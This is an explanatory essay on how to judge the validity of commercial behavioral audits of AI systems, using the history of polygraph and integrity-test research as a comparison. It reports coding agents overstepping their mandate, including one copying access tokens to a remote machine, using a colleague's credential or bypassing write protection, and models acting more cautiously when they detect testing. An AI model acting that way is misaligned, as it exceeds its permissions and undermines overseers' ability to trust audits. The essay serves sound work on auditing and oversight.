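# Validity standards for commercial behavioral audits of AI systems

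## What is a commercial behavioral audit, and what would make it valid?

A behavioral audit is an outside assessment of an AI system based on what it does in tests. The auditor puts the system into situations in which it could deceive a user, overstep its instructions or help with something dangerous, records what it does, and reports the result to the developer, its customers or a regulator. An auditor that charges a fee for this, whether a firm or a non-profit institute, is an audit vendor. Anyone who relies on the vendor's report needs to know whether a system with one of these problems would have failed the tests.

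Demand for such audits is growing quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs an assessment firm and has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the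 gap is real. Closing it would not be enough, because an independent and well-qualified auditor can still use a test that does not work.

The word "audit" does little to define a commercial behavioral audit. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that dealt with audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings. Terminology and methods varied widely even among those 58, and nearly two thirds proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one.

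### The steps of an audit

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes an audit small enough to follow from beginning to end. It is a research paper, not a client report, but a vendor would have to take much the same steps.

The auditor first picks a property to judge. Lim and Neo chose "overeagerness" in coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but takes actions, sometimes reckless ones, that a reasonable user would not expect. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user asked a model only to keep a job running, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. The definition depends on a judgment about what a reasonable user would expect.

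Lim and Neo wrote three scenarios. In the first, the user only asks "how" and "why" questions, so the agent should not change anything. In the second, the agent has to submit some code, its own credential fails, and a valid credential belonging to a named colleague is in a nearby file. In the third, the agent must edit a file that turns out to be write-protected, and it can either respect the protection or bypass it. The scenarios are deliberately narrow, which makes it easier to tell whether the behavior occurred, but the audit then has to infer a general tendency from three situations.

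Then the auditor runs the tests. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public dataset, cut each one at a natural point, and had a second AI model play the user and the computer environment for up to three more exchanges. They ran each scenario with each of three models (Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro), for a total of 900 runs. The models worked under a minimal imitation of a commercial coding product's instructions. A customer buys the whole product, with its own instructions, tools and safeguards, and could see different behavior. Measures for responsible AI often focus on the model. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57 percent of them targeted the model and 3 percent the full system.

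Reading 900 transcripts by hand is tedious, so other AI models usually do the scoring. Lim and Neo used a narrow judge for each scenario, which recorded whether the behavior occurred and whether the verdict was a close call, and a broad judge, which rated from 1 to 10 how far the agent had exceeded its mandate and how serious the consequences were. They checked both kinds of judge by hand. Such checks are necessary. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice assistants, warns that a detailed judging prompt does not by itself make a judge reliable. Its own check of the judges covered twelve samples and was not blind, which the paper acknowledges is far too little. It says a proper study would have people label the same calls without knowing which model produced them, and would report how often the judges agree with the people and how much the judges' verdicts change when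 they score the same call again.

An auditor needs a threshold to turn scores into a verdict. Lim and Neo could do without one because they were comparing models, but a vendor often needs one. The three models' averages on the broad scale, 1.53, 1.50 and 1.38, look harmless, but the narrow judges found the unwanted behavior in 1 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the scenario and the model. In the credential scenario, the range was 1 to 6 percent. Whether a coding agent should pass if it uses a colleague's identity once in a hundred opportunities cannot be determined from the data. The vendor, the client or a regulator has to decide what rate is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

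The choice of scenarios matters as much as the pass mark. Of the three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra on protected files, and Kimi K3 on treating questions as orders. If a vendor had tested only one of these scenarios, its choice would have determined which model ranked last.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for the final report to set out the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) asks for more detail about the evidence. For every record that supports a conclusion, the auditor would declare whether the observation ran to completion, what population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. The auditor would also publish its rate of false flags wherever that rate has been measured.

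Even a full report leaves out much of how an audit was done. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that audit conclusions can be "silently manufactured by implementation details" that the reader cannot see. Li, Fan and Zhuang examined their own audit of two models on five safety benchmarks, demonstrated five kinds of failure in the procedure, and found that no result qualified as "confirmatory" under their six-point check. The case study is small, and they present it as an illustration, but it shows that competent people can produce clean-looking audit numbers that do not survive inspection.

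### Controls reviews, benchmarks and certificates

Companies buy several other things under the name of assurance, and some vendors sell them together with behavioral audits.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which uses financial auditing as its model, distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company does the testing and the auditor evaluates its evidence and policies. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification can save effort when the company has an internal audit team. Desai describes a new joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination, an established review of a firm's controls based on documents and procedures, with a certification called AIUC-1 that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Buyers should assess the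 two kinds of evidence separately, because a company with exemplary procedures can still ship an agent that uses other people's credentials without permission. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of a model in isolation cannot establish that the company around it is safe.

Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do, usually on tasks with a right answer. A behavioral audit concerns what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. One worry with benchmarks is that a system can get a good score through a shortcut, such as access to the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a procedure for finding runs in which a shortcut means the score no longer supports the claim about capability. In a behavioral audit, a system gets a good score by not doing something, so it can pass because it is incompetent. For example, an agent that never opens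 the file with the colleague's credential will pass the credential scenario without showing any restraint.

A certificate is a verdict that a system or company meets a stated standard. It may rest on a behavioral audit, a review of controls, or both. Certificates are attractive because people can act on them, and for that reason *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* holds that an external audit must produce a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. But AI systems change faster than certificates do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically once their key assumptions are no longer true.

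All of this can lead to false assurance, meaning confidence in a system that its audit does not justify. Desai describes one case, in which the evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, the report is favorable, and customers take it for an endorsement of the whole system. Clearer reports would help with that, but not with a test that misses the problem it is meant to detect. Readers also need evidence about the test itself, because a clean result from a test that misses the problem looks the same as a clean result from a good test.

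### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and statisticians have long had names for this kind of evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of US scientists, explains several of these terms using the example of an airport X-ray machine.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a repeated test gives the same result. X-ray screening is reliable if the same items show up when a bag goes through twice, two operators identify the same items in one image, and turning the bag on its side makes no difference. Similarly, an AI audit can be checked by running the same scenario again, having a second judge score the same transcript, and varying a scenario's wording without changing its substance. Lim and Neo ran each combination of session, scenario and model only once, so their rates summarize a hundred different sessions but don't show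 whether any one session would give the same result again.

*Criterion validity*, or accuracy, is how well test results match an independently established truth. An X-ray operator has it if they correctly identify both dangerous and harmless objects over a series of trials. Reliability does not guarantee criterion validity, because a machine can give perfectly consistent results and still miss every ceramic knife.

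*Construct validity* is how well theory and evidence support the claim that a test measures a given property. For the X-ray machine, the theory explains how different materials register in the image. It gives grounds for confidence in the machine's results for objects hidden or altered in new ways. Trials alone cannot give that confidence, and the National Research Council notes that accuracy may look impressive simply because the trials included no attempts at concealment.

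Polygraph testing assumes that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the machine records and the examiner scores. This chain is weak because people differ in how arousal shows in the body, and because arousal has many causes besides lying. A behavioral audit also depends on a chain of conditions. The model must have a fairly stable tendency, the scenario must provoke it, the tendency must show in the transcript, and the judge must recognize it. If any of these conditions fails, a flawed model can pass the audit.

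*External validity* is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds elsewhere, above all in actual use. In the airport example, trials with holiday suitcases may not predict well how the machine performs on air freight. The National Research Council makes the same point about the polygraph, which could be more accurate in criminal investigations than in employee screening. AI systems add the complication of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which models given the same tasks tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user to be an employee of an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

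Lim and Neo started from real sessions for this reason. A judge model had to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one of which was always a real session. It picked their audits 42 percent of the time, the real sessions underlying those audits 43 percent of the time, and scenarios that an AI auditor had invented from scratch 29 percent of the time. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a transcript can look real to a judge without the model behaving as it would at work.

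### Test results against the truth

Criterion validity is the easiest of the four to express in numbers. Suppose a vendor audits 100 systems and someone knows which 10 of them have the problem.

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit flags the system** | *a* = 7 (true positives) | *b* = 18 (false positives) | 25 |
| **Audit clears the system** | *c* = 3 (false negatives) | *d* = 72 (true negatives) | 75 |
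| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of systems with the problem that the audit flags: *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 7/10 = 70 percent.
- Specificity, the share of systems without the problem that the audit clears: *d* / (*b* + *d*) = 72/90 = 80 percent.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged systems that have the problem: *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 7/25 = 28 percent.
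- Negative predictive value, the share of cleared systems that are free of it: *d* / (*c* + *d*) = 72/75 = 96 percent.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the test at a given threshold. The two predictive values also depend on the base rate, the share of all tested systems that have the problem, which is 10 percent here. A single accuracy figure can hide all four measures. The audit in the table gets 79 of 100 systems right, while a vendor who cleared every system without examining any would get 90 right.

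A test's detection rate and false positive rate also depend on its threshold. The National Research Council gives the example of a test of fixed, fairly good quality. With a lenient threshold, it catches 50 percent of deceptive people and wrongly flags 12 percent of truthful ones. With a suspicious threshold, it catches 88 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. A vendor that advertises its detection rate without its false positive rate has therefore told the buyer very little.

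Filling in the columns is hard because somebody has to know the truth independently of the test. At the airport, an inspector can open the bag. The US Department of Energy's polygraph program for screening employees had no comparable check, nor even a settled definition of its target. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed a "significant response" and were cleared after admitting minor security infractions. Assuming nobody was hiding something worse, these were 85 false positives if the target was serious breaches, but they were correct detections if the target was any infraction. The committee heard repeatedly, however, that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, the test presumably missed many of the others who had. The examiners seemed to use the broad definition for people who failed and the narrow one for people who passed.

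AI auditors can make the same mistake, and it can also be unclear whether a "case" is a single transcript or a whole system. Checking a judge model by hand, as Lim and Neo did, shows how well it classifies transcripts, but a customer wants to know how well the audit classifies systems. A vendor that reports the judge's accuracy has not established the audit's accuracy. The judge could classify every transcript correctly and the audit could still clear a dangerous system, because none of the scenarios elicited the dangerous behavior.

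### Why the polygraph and the integrity test

Two older commercial tests ran into these problems decades ago: the polygraph, which records bodily responses to questions, and the integrity test, a written questionnaire that employers buy to predict theft and other misconduct by job applicants. Vendors sold both as ways to reveal a hidden disposition from outward responses, which is also the aim of a behavioral audit, and both were widely used before their accuracy was settled. Defenders of both pointed to their utility, meaning practical benefits such as deterrence or confessions, which a test can produce without being accurate. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because AI auditors can be tested in a way that the older tests could not. Developers can deliberately train a flaw into a model, called a planted problem, and score auditors on whether they find it, whereas nobody can install a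 dishonest disposition in a job applicant to check a questionnaire. Audit vendors therefore have less excuse than polygraph examiners did for lacking evidence of accuracy.

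## What did scientific reviews find about the polygraph?

Two official US reviews, in 1983 and 2003, examined the evidence for the polygraph's accuracy and reached similar conclusions. In investigations of a particular crime, the polygraph separates liars from truthful people better than chance. That result does not carry over to screening employees for spies, the use the government most wanted.

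### The comparison question test

The polygraph records breathing, skin conductance, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, but it cannot detect a lie. People differ so much in how strongly their bodies react that the examiner can learn nothing from the size of one reaction, and instead compares a person's reactions to different questions.

The most common polygraph format, the comparison question test, scores two kinds of question, usually three of each. A relevant question concerns the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a certain file home. A comparison question is vaguer and concerns something else, such as whether, before the age of 18, the person stole from anyone who trusted them. In an interview beforehand, the examiner tries to make the person anxious about the comparison questions, and either expects them to lie in reply or tells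 them to. A guilty person should then react more to the relevant questions, because lying about those is more dangerous for them, while an innocent person should react more to the comparison questions, because they are lying only about those. Examiners commonly score each difference in reaction from −3 to +3 and add up the scores. They judge the person deceptive if the total passes one cutoff and truthful if it passes the other, and they call anything in between inconclusive.

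The National Research Council explains that for the polygraph to work, lying about the relevant question must produce a different mental state from the one the comparison questions produce. That state must have its own bodily signs, the instrument must record them, and the scoring must identify them. Nothing unrelated to deception may produce the same pattern, so it is not enough to show that lying causes arousal and that the chart records arousal. Researchers have offered several theories of why this should work, but the council's committee found that nobody had investigated any of them in detail for the polygraph.

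The test is weakest with innocent suspects, because they also know which question could ruin them. In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by the British security research center CREST, a critic of the test imagines an examiner asking O. J. Simpson whether he murdered his wife. The question would produce a strong reaction whether he was guilty or innocent. An innocent man would pass only if a question about some minor wrong in his past disturbed him at least as much.

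The same critic favors the concealed information test, in which the examiner asks about details that only the culprit would know and offers, say, six possible answers. An innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer, and less than a 5 percent chance of doing so on two questions in a row. But the examiner needs a known event with secret details. Someone screening employees has neither, and has to ask questions like "Have you engaged in an act of sabotage?" That is about as general as a comparison question, which plausibly makes reactions to the two harder to tell apart.

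### The 1983 review

In March 1983 a presidential directive let US agencies require employees to take polygraph tests in leak investigations. In October the administration also permitted polygraph screening across the government for people with access to highly classified information. A House committee had asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to examine the evidence, and the office published its review as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). Some earlier reviews had found the test almost 100 percent accurate, while others had found it little better than chance.

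For investigations of specific crimes, the Office of Technology Assessment found ten field studies and fourteen simulations that met minimum standards. In the field studies, examiners correctly identified an average of 86 percent of guilty people and 76 percent of innocent people, although the figure for innocent people ranged from 12.5 to 94 percent. In the simulations, the averages were 64 and 58 percent. Much of that gap comes from inconclusive results, which the Office counted as failures. About a quarter of participants in the simulations got no verdict, and outright errors were no more common than in the field studies.

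The Office declined to give a single validity figure for the polygraph. It concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph performed better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant."

The Office found hardly any research on using the polygraph to screen employees and applicants. A 1975 study of government job applicants showed that different examiners read the charts alike, which is evidence of reliability but doesn't show whether the readings were right. In a 1981 simulation, the polygraph detected 75 percent of deceptive responses, but the subjects were students and the questions had nothing to do with national security. A 1980 survey for the intelligence agencies rated the polygraph the most productive background investigation technique. The Office classed the survey as a study of utility because nobody had independently verified the cases. The CIA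 said that classified research supported its program, but the Office did not review that research.

The National Security Agency defended the polygraph differently. It said it cared most about what people disclosed in the interviews before and after the test, and did not use the test to sort truth from deception. With this defense, the agency gave up the claim that the instrument detects lies, though interrogating people this way may be reasonable. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors but did not restrict government programs.

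### The 2003 review and its accuracy index

The US Department of Energy, which was using the polygraph to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories, funded the second review, by the National Research Council, according to the review's front matter. The committee examined 194 studies. To be included, a study had to establish the truth independently of the polygraph, test both guilty and innocent people, use scorers who did not know which was which, and give enough detail to repeat the procedure and calculate accuracy. Only 57 studies met minimal standards and had usable numbers, and few of those were good enough for the main US science agencies to fund. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Four of them imitated screening by asking general questions after the incident.

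The committee expressed accuracy as an index, *A*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of liars a test catches against the share of truthful people it wrongly flags, as the test's threshold moves from lenient to suspicious. Guessing produces a diagonal line with half of the square beneath it, so *A* is 0.5. *A* is 1 for a perfect test, which catches every liar without a false alarm. In pairs of charts from one liar and one truthful person, a test with an *A* of 0.86 will correctly identify the liar's chart 86 percent of the time.

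Examiners judge one person at a time against a threshold, which is harder than judging a matched pair, so an index of 0.86 does not mean they are right about 86 percent of people. The National Research Council calculates that an index of 0.9 corresponds to 82 percent correct, and an index of 0.8 to 72.5 percent, when the threshold is equally accurate for liars and truthful people. By the same method, 0.86 corresponds to about 78 percent. With any other threshold, the percentage correct also depends on what share of the people tested are lying.

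Another reason the committee distrusted percentages is that an examiner can look very accurate by calling the difficult cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine sets of screening data from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of cases without a verdict ranged from 0 to 50 percent. The index is much less sensitive to such exclusions.

The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets with 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven field datasets with 582 tests. Both medians are well above guessing, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. But results varied widely across studies. Among those with a false positive rate of roughly 10 percent, the share of guilty people caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent, and the council's committee had little success in explaining why.

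### Why accuracy in use is probably lower

The committee expected the polygraph to do worse in ordinary use than in either kind of study, partly because medical tests usually do. Developers try a new medical test on clear-cut cases, with fresh materials and expert technicians. Clinics then use it on patients who have milder cases or several illnesses at once. Polygraph laboratories likewise had well-maintained equipment, skilled examiners, and students or military trainees who had committed a simple mock crime shortly before.

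The effect of higher stakes is less clear. They might make the test more accurate if guilty people react more strongly because they have more to lose, or less accurate if innocent people react more strongly because they fear a false accusation. The committee found no adequate data on this question.

The evidence for screening was even thinner. One study of the Energy Department's screening examination had an index of 0.90, but its procedure favored the test. When a truthful participant failed, the examiner questioned them further to look for an innocent explanation, and researchers could drop the participant if the examiner found one. Nobody looked for reasons to drop liars the test had caught. The reported false positive rate was therefore too low. An audit vendor would likewise understate its false positive rate if it discarded false alarms that it could explain.

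Only one available study reported results from real screening, and it covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the research the committee examined, and the study did not meet the committee's quality standards.

Most of the money for polygraph research came from agencies that relied on the polygraph, and the Defense Department institute that sponsored studies also trained examiners, which raised further concerns about bias. The National Research Council heard reports that findings had been suppressed and that researchers had lost their positions, but it did not investigate these reports. Two agencies did not provide unclassified studies that it requested. The council found little difference when it compared results by source of funding, but the comparison was crude because the sources were often hard to separate, so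 it does not settle whether the research was biased.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a more accurate test than the polygraph would work poorly for screening, because spies are so rare. The National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve. The agency could choose a suspicious threshold, which would catch 80 percent of the spies, or a lenient one, which would catch 20 percent.

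| | Suspicious threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |

With the suspicious threshold, the agency has 1,606 people to investigate, of whom 8, or about one in 200, are spies. The test does not help identify which ones. Loyal employees who failed may remain under suspicion for years. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved cases, which effectively suspended the officers' careers.

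With the lenient threshold, the test classifies over 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly and puts only 39 loyal employees under suspicion, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Passing at the suspicious threshold would have lowered it to about 1 in 4,200.

Suppose police give the same test to 10,000 suspects, half of whom are guilty. At the suspicious threshold 4,800 people fail, and 4,000 of them, or 83 percent, are guilty. The result differs because far more of the people tested are guilty, not because the test is more accurate. An examiner could therefore have years of real success in criminal cases and still have no reason to expect the same success when screening scientists who are almost all loyal.

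Agencies seemed to have chosen lenient thresholds without stating the consequences. The Defense Department reported that 290 people, or 3 percent, gave significant responses or disclosed something substantive in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations. In the table's example, a threshold that catches most spies fails 16 percent of examinees. The National Research Council inferred from such figures that most people who posed serious security threats would pass these tests.

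*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The Energy Department later said it would test far fewer people under a "specific-cause" standard (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

### Admissions that count as successes

The Energy Department's polygraph program appeared to have a perfect record because its examiners counted a failed test as correct if the person admitted even a minor infraction. All 85 people who had shown a significant response had admitted something, and some of the program's representatives took this as proof of high accuracy.

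As a simple check, the National Research Council suggested interrogating people who had passed as though they had failed. If almost everyone with a clearance has some small lapse to confess, these people would have confessed too, and the 85 admissions would provide no evidence about the polygraph.

The admissions could also do harm. In several simulated screening studies, examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. Suppose a spy fails the test, the examiner follows up on the wrong question, and the spy admits to having once discussed work at home. The examiner takes that admission as the explanation for the chart, and the case is closed and recorded as a success even though the spying was missed.

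### Confessions as proof of guilt

Many field studies of criminal cases use confessions to establish who was guilty. A confession is usually better evidence than a polygraph chart, but the polygraph result influences who confesses. Examiners press people who fail the test, and people who pass have little reason to confess.

The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects. The polygraph catches 200 of them and misses 100, so its true sensitivity is 67 percent. Of those who failed the test, 30 percent (60 people) confess, compared with 10 percent (10 people) of those who passed. A researcher who studies only cases confirmed by confession has 70 guilty people, 60 of whom failed. The researcher would calculate a sensitivity of 86 percent from this sample, which excludes the 90 guilty people who passed and did not confess.

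The psychologist William Iacono took the argument to its extreme with a thought experiment in which a test no better than chance appears highly accurate. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a later review by Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, relies on it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose police have 80 burglaries, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph that fails people at random half the time. The examiner tests the suspects one after the other and stops to interrogate the first who fails. Guilty people who fail always confess, and nobody else does.

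In 40 of the burglaries, the guilty suspect is tested first, and 20 of these suspects fail and confess. In the other 40, the innocent suspect is tested first. Twenty of these suspects fail but say nothing useful under interrogation, so their cases go unsolved. The other 20 pass, so the examiner tests the guilty suspect in each case. Ten of those guilty suspects fail and confess, which also clears the 10 innocent people tested before them. The police have solved 30 burglaries, and their files on these cases contain 30 guilty people who failed and 10 innocent people who passed. The polygraph was right in all 40 of these tests because all its mistakes are in the 50 unsolved cases.

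Defenders of the polygraph, such as Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, object that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar treat a thought experiment as evidence and that most of their case is unsupported speculation. They have a point, since real examiners do not follow such tidy rules and nobody knows how large the distortion is. The thought experiment also has no bearing on laboratory studies, where the experimenter knows who committed the mock crime, and those studies do find accuracy above chance. It shows that a worthless test could still score high in confession-based field studies, and that more studies of the same kind would not help, but it does not show that the polygraph is worthless.

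### Countermeasures

Nearly all of these accuracy figures come from people who were not trying to beat the test, whereas a spy would be. People have some conscious control over the signals the polygraph records, and someone who strengthens their reactions to the comparison questions will look more truthful.

In a series of laboratory studies, Charles Honts, first author on the favorable meta-analysis, and his colleagues briefly trained people in physical countermeasures, sometimes combined with mental ones. The training made deceptive subjects substantially harder to detect, and in most of the studies examiners were poor at noticing the countermeasures. The National Research Council was cautious about these results because the studies used mock crimes and came largely from one group of researchers. It found no studies of people with long training and a strong motive, the case that matters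 most to a security agency. Innocent people also use countermeasures because they reasonably fear an unreliable test, and some evidence suggests that this can make them look guilty.

The nearest counterpart to countermeasures in an AI audit is a model that can detect testing.

### Validity, utility and false security

Many people who ran polygraph programs valued them less for the charts than for getting applicants to confess to things they had hidden and, perhaps, for keeping spies away. Soviet handlers reportedly told John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for them, to retire before taking any post that required a polygraph test.

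The committee accepted that such benefits were plausible, but refused to count them as evidence of validity. A test that cannot detect lies may still produce these benefits if people believe it works. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received any. Only 1 in 20 admitted it under ordinary questioning, compared with 13 in 20 when students were attached to a fake lie detector.

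Real programs depend heavily on admissions too. The FBI told the committee that it had given about 27,000 polygraph tests to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive. In almost 4,000 of these cases, the applicant had admitted something, so fewer than 1,800 rejections could have been based on the chart alone. The agencies did not record when in the examination people made their admissions, so nobody could determine how many followed from a correct reading. Some confessions may also be false. Researchers used a bogus polygraph to show innocent people a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft, and 17 percent later admitted to the theft.

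A placebo-controlled trial, like those used in medicine, could separate the two effects. Some people would take a real polygraph test and others a sham test that used someone else's charts, and neither the examiner nor the person tested would know which it was. If both tests produced the same number of true confessions, the real charts would be contributing nothing. The committee found no study that had tried this.

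This kind of utility depends on people believing in the test, which is dangerous when the officials who use the results believe in it too. The National Research Council found a widespread view in federal agencies that someone who passes is "cleared." Some agencies gave new employees who had passed the same access to classified material as everyone else before their background checks were complete. The committee also heard suggestions that staff might watch their colleagues less closely in places where everybody took the test. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, never faced a polygraph program like the one the bureau set up after his arrest. The committee thought he probably could have passed three such tests in 15 years of spying, even without countermeasures. An agency that relaxed its other precautions because he passed would have been worse off than one that didn't use the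 polygraph.

### The dispute since 2003

Researchers still disagree about the comparison question test. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the 15 years of research after the 2003 report and concluded, as the report had, that the test has a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. They dispute proponents' claims that the test is at least 90 percent accurate. They also argue that many writers have misrepresented the 2003 analysis as a finding of high accuracy, which is an easy mistake to make if one reads the report's accuracy index as a percentage.

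Two years later, Honts and colleagues took the opposite side, concluding from a much larger collection of 138 datasets that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results generalize to the field. They set a low bar for inclusion, accepting studies that earlier reviewers had found substandard, so that they could test whether accuracy varied with the setting and the people involved. The correlation between guilt and the test result was 0.69, with inconclusive results scored halfway between truthful and deceptive. That would mean about 85 percent of results were correct if half of the people tested were guilty, errors fell equally on guilty and innocent people, and every test gave a verdict. They found no publication bias, and accuracy rose with the motivation of the people tested, contrary to the fear that higher stakes would make the test less accurate.

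Both sides have professional commitments. Honts has spent decades on polygraph research, and Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection technology. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar are longstanding critics. The two sides don't differ much on the polygraph's accuracy in experiments, which the 2003 committee also found to be well above chance. They disagree about whether experiments predict accuracy in real cases. The meta-analysis found that results are fairly stable across settings, which gives some support to the view that they do. That support would be stronger if the field results were trustworthy. If confessions inflate the field figures, agreement between field and laboratory results could hide a real drop in accuracy outside the laboratory. Honts and colleagues acknowledge limitations in the field research, as well as problems within the profession that lower accuracy in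 practice.

Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) continued the argument in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, a reply to another defender of the test. *Lie Detection*, a broader review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that physiological methods do better than unaided human judgment of body language, but that detection rates remain well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt." It recommends the utmost caution.

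None of this evidence justifies using the polygraph for screening. The favorable meta-analysis concerns a test used mainly in criminal investigations, and it too describes spies as likely to be very rare among the people agencies screen. Better evidence would have to come from real screening programs in which someone knew beforehand who was lying. The National Research Council suggested training actors to lie or tell the truth and sending them to polygraph examiners as if they were ordinary applicants for sensitive jobs. In 2003 it could not find any field experiments on the polygraph's validity.

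## Why did researchers disagree about integrity tests?

An integrity test should be easier to check than a polygraph, because an employer can give the questionnaire to hundreds of applicants, hire them whatever their scores, and record who later steals. Researchers have run studies like this for decades and still disagree about the results. In the early 1990s, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, estimated the average correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.34, while another in 2012 estimated it at 0.15.

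### Two kinds of questionnaire

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had reviewed the polygraph in 1983, examined these questionnaires in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). It reported an estimate that 5,000 to 6,000 US businesses used them, mainly to screen applicants for less skilled jobs such as store clerk.

Overt tests use direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether it is stealing to take small items home from work, how easy it is to get away with stealing, and what percentage of the people the applicant knows would never steal. Some also include questions about the applicant's own past thefts.

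Personality-based tests have a disguised purpose. Applicants answer questions about how often they blush or make the bed, or whether the statement "I like to take chances" is true of them. Publishers have claimed that these tests measure traits as different as hostility, moral reasoning and energy level. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspected that the tests all measure largely the same trait, conscientiousness.

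Publishers sold both kinds of test as scientifically validated, and demand grew after the 1988 ban on most private polygraph testing. Many customers had no psychologist to interpret a score, so most publishers who did the scoring reported a simple verdict, such as "recommend" or "not acceptable." They warned employers not to rely on the test alone, but claimed in their marketing that the tests could reduce theft, without mentioning other hiring checks. Some publishers also suggested that an employer sued for hiring a dangerous person could cite the test as evidence of care. OTA found no published case of an employer trying this defense. Most lawsuits over dangerous hires concern violence, which few of the tests were said to predict.

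### The 1990 study

OTA concluded that the research did not clearly support or refute the claim that integrity tests predict dishonest behavior. It declined to call the tests valid or invalid, explaining that ordinary readers take "valid" to mean fully reliable, while some scientists apply the word to any test that does somewhat better than chance.

It found five studies in which employers had hired people regardless of their scores and later recorded who was caught stealing, or something close to that. In the largest, the outcome was dismissal for dishonesty:

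| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed for dishonesty** | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| **Not dismissed for dishonesty** | 2,145 | 1,554 | 3,699 |
| **Total** | 2,220 | 1,570 | 3,790 |

The test did better than chance. It failed 82 percent of the employees whom the company later dismissed for dishonesty and 58 percent of the others. But the company dismissed only 75 (3.4 percent) of the 2,220 people who failed.

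Across the five studies, employers never caught 73 to 97 percent of the people who had failed the test. They also never caught at least 94 percent of those who had passed, but this is weak evidence for the test because the figure was also high among employees overall. In the largest study, 97.6 percent of all employees avoided dismissal for dishonesty, compared with 99.0 percent of those who passed.

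Some people who failed and kept their jobs had presumably stolen without being caught. Employers in the five studies detected theft by 2 to 10 percent of employees. In a separate survey of more than 9,000 workers, 35 percent of those in retail admitted some kind of theft. The most common kind was misuse of the staff discount, and only about 7 percent had taken merchandise. OTA accepted that its counts of wrongly flagged people might therefore be too high, but neither it nor the publishers could say by how much.

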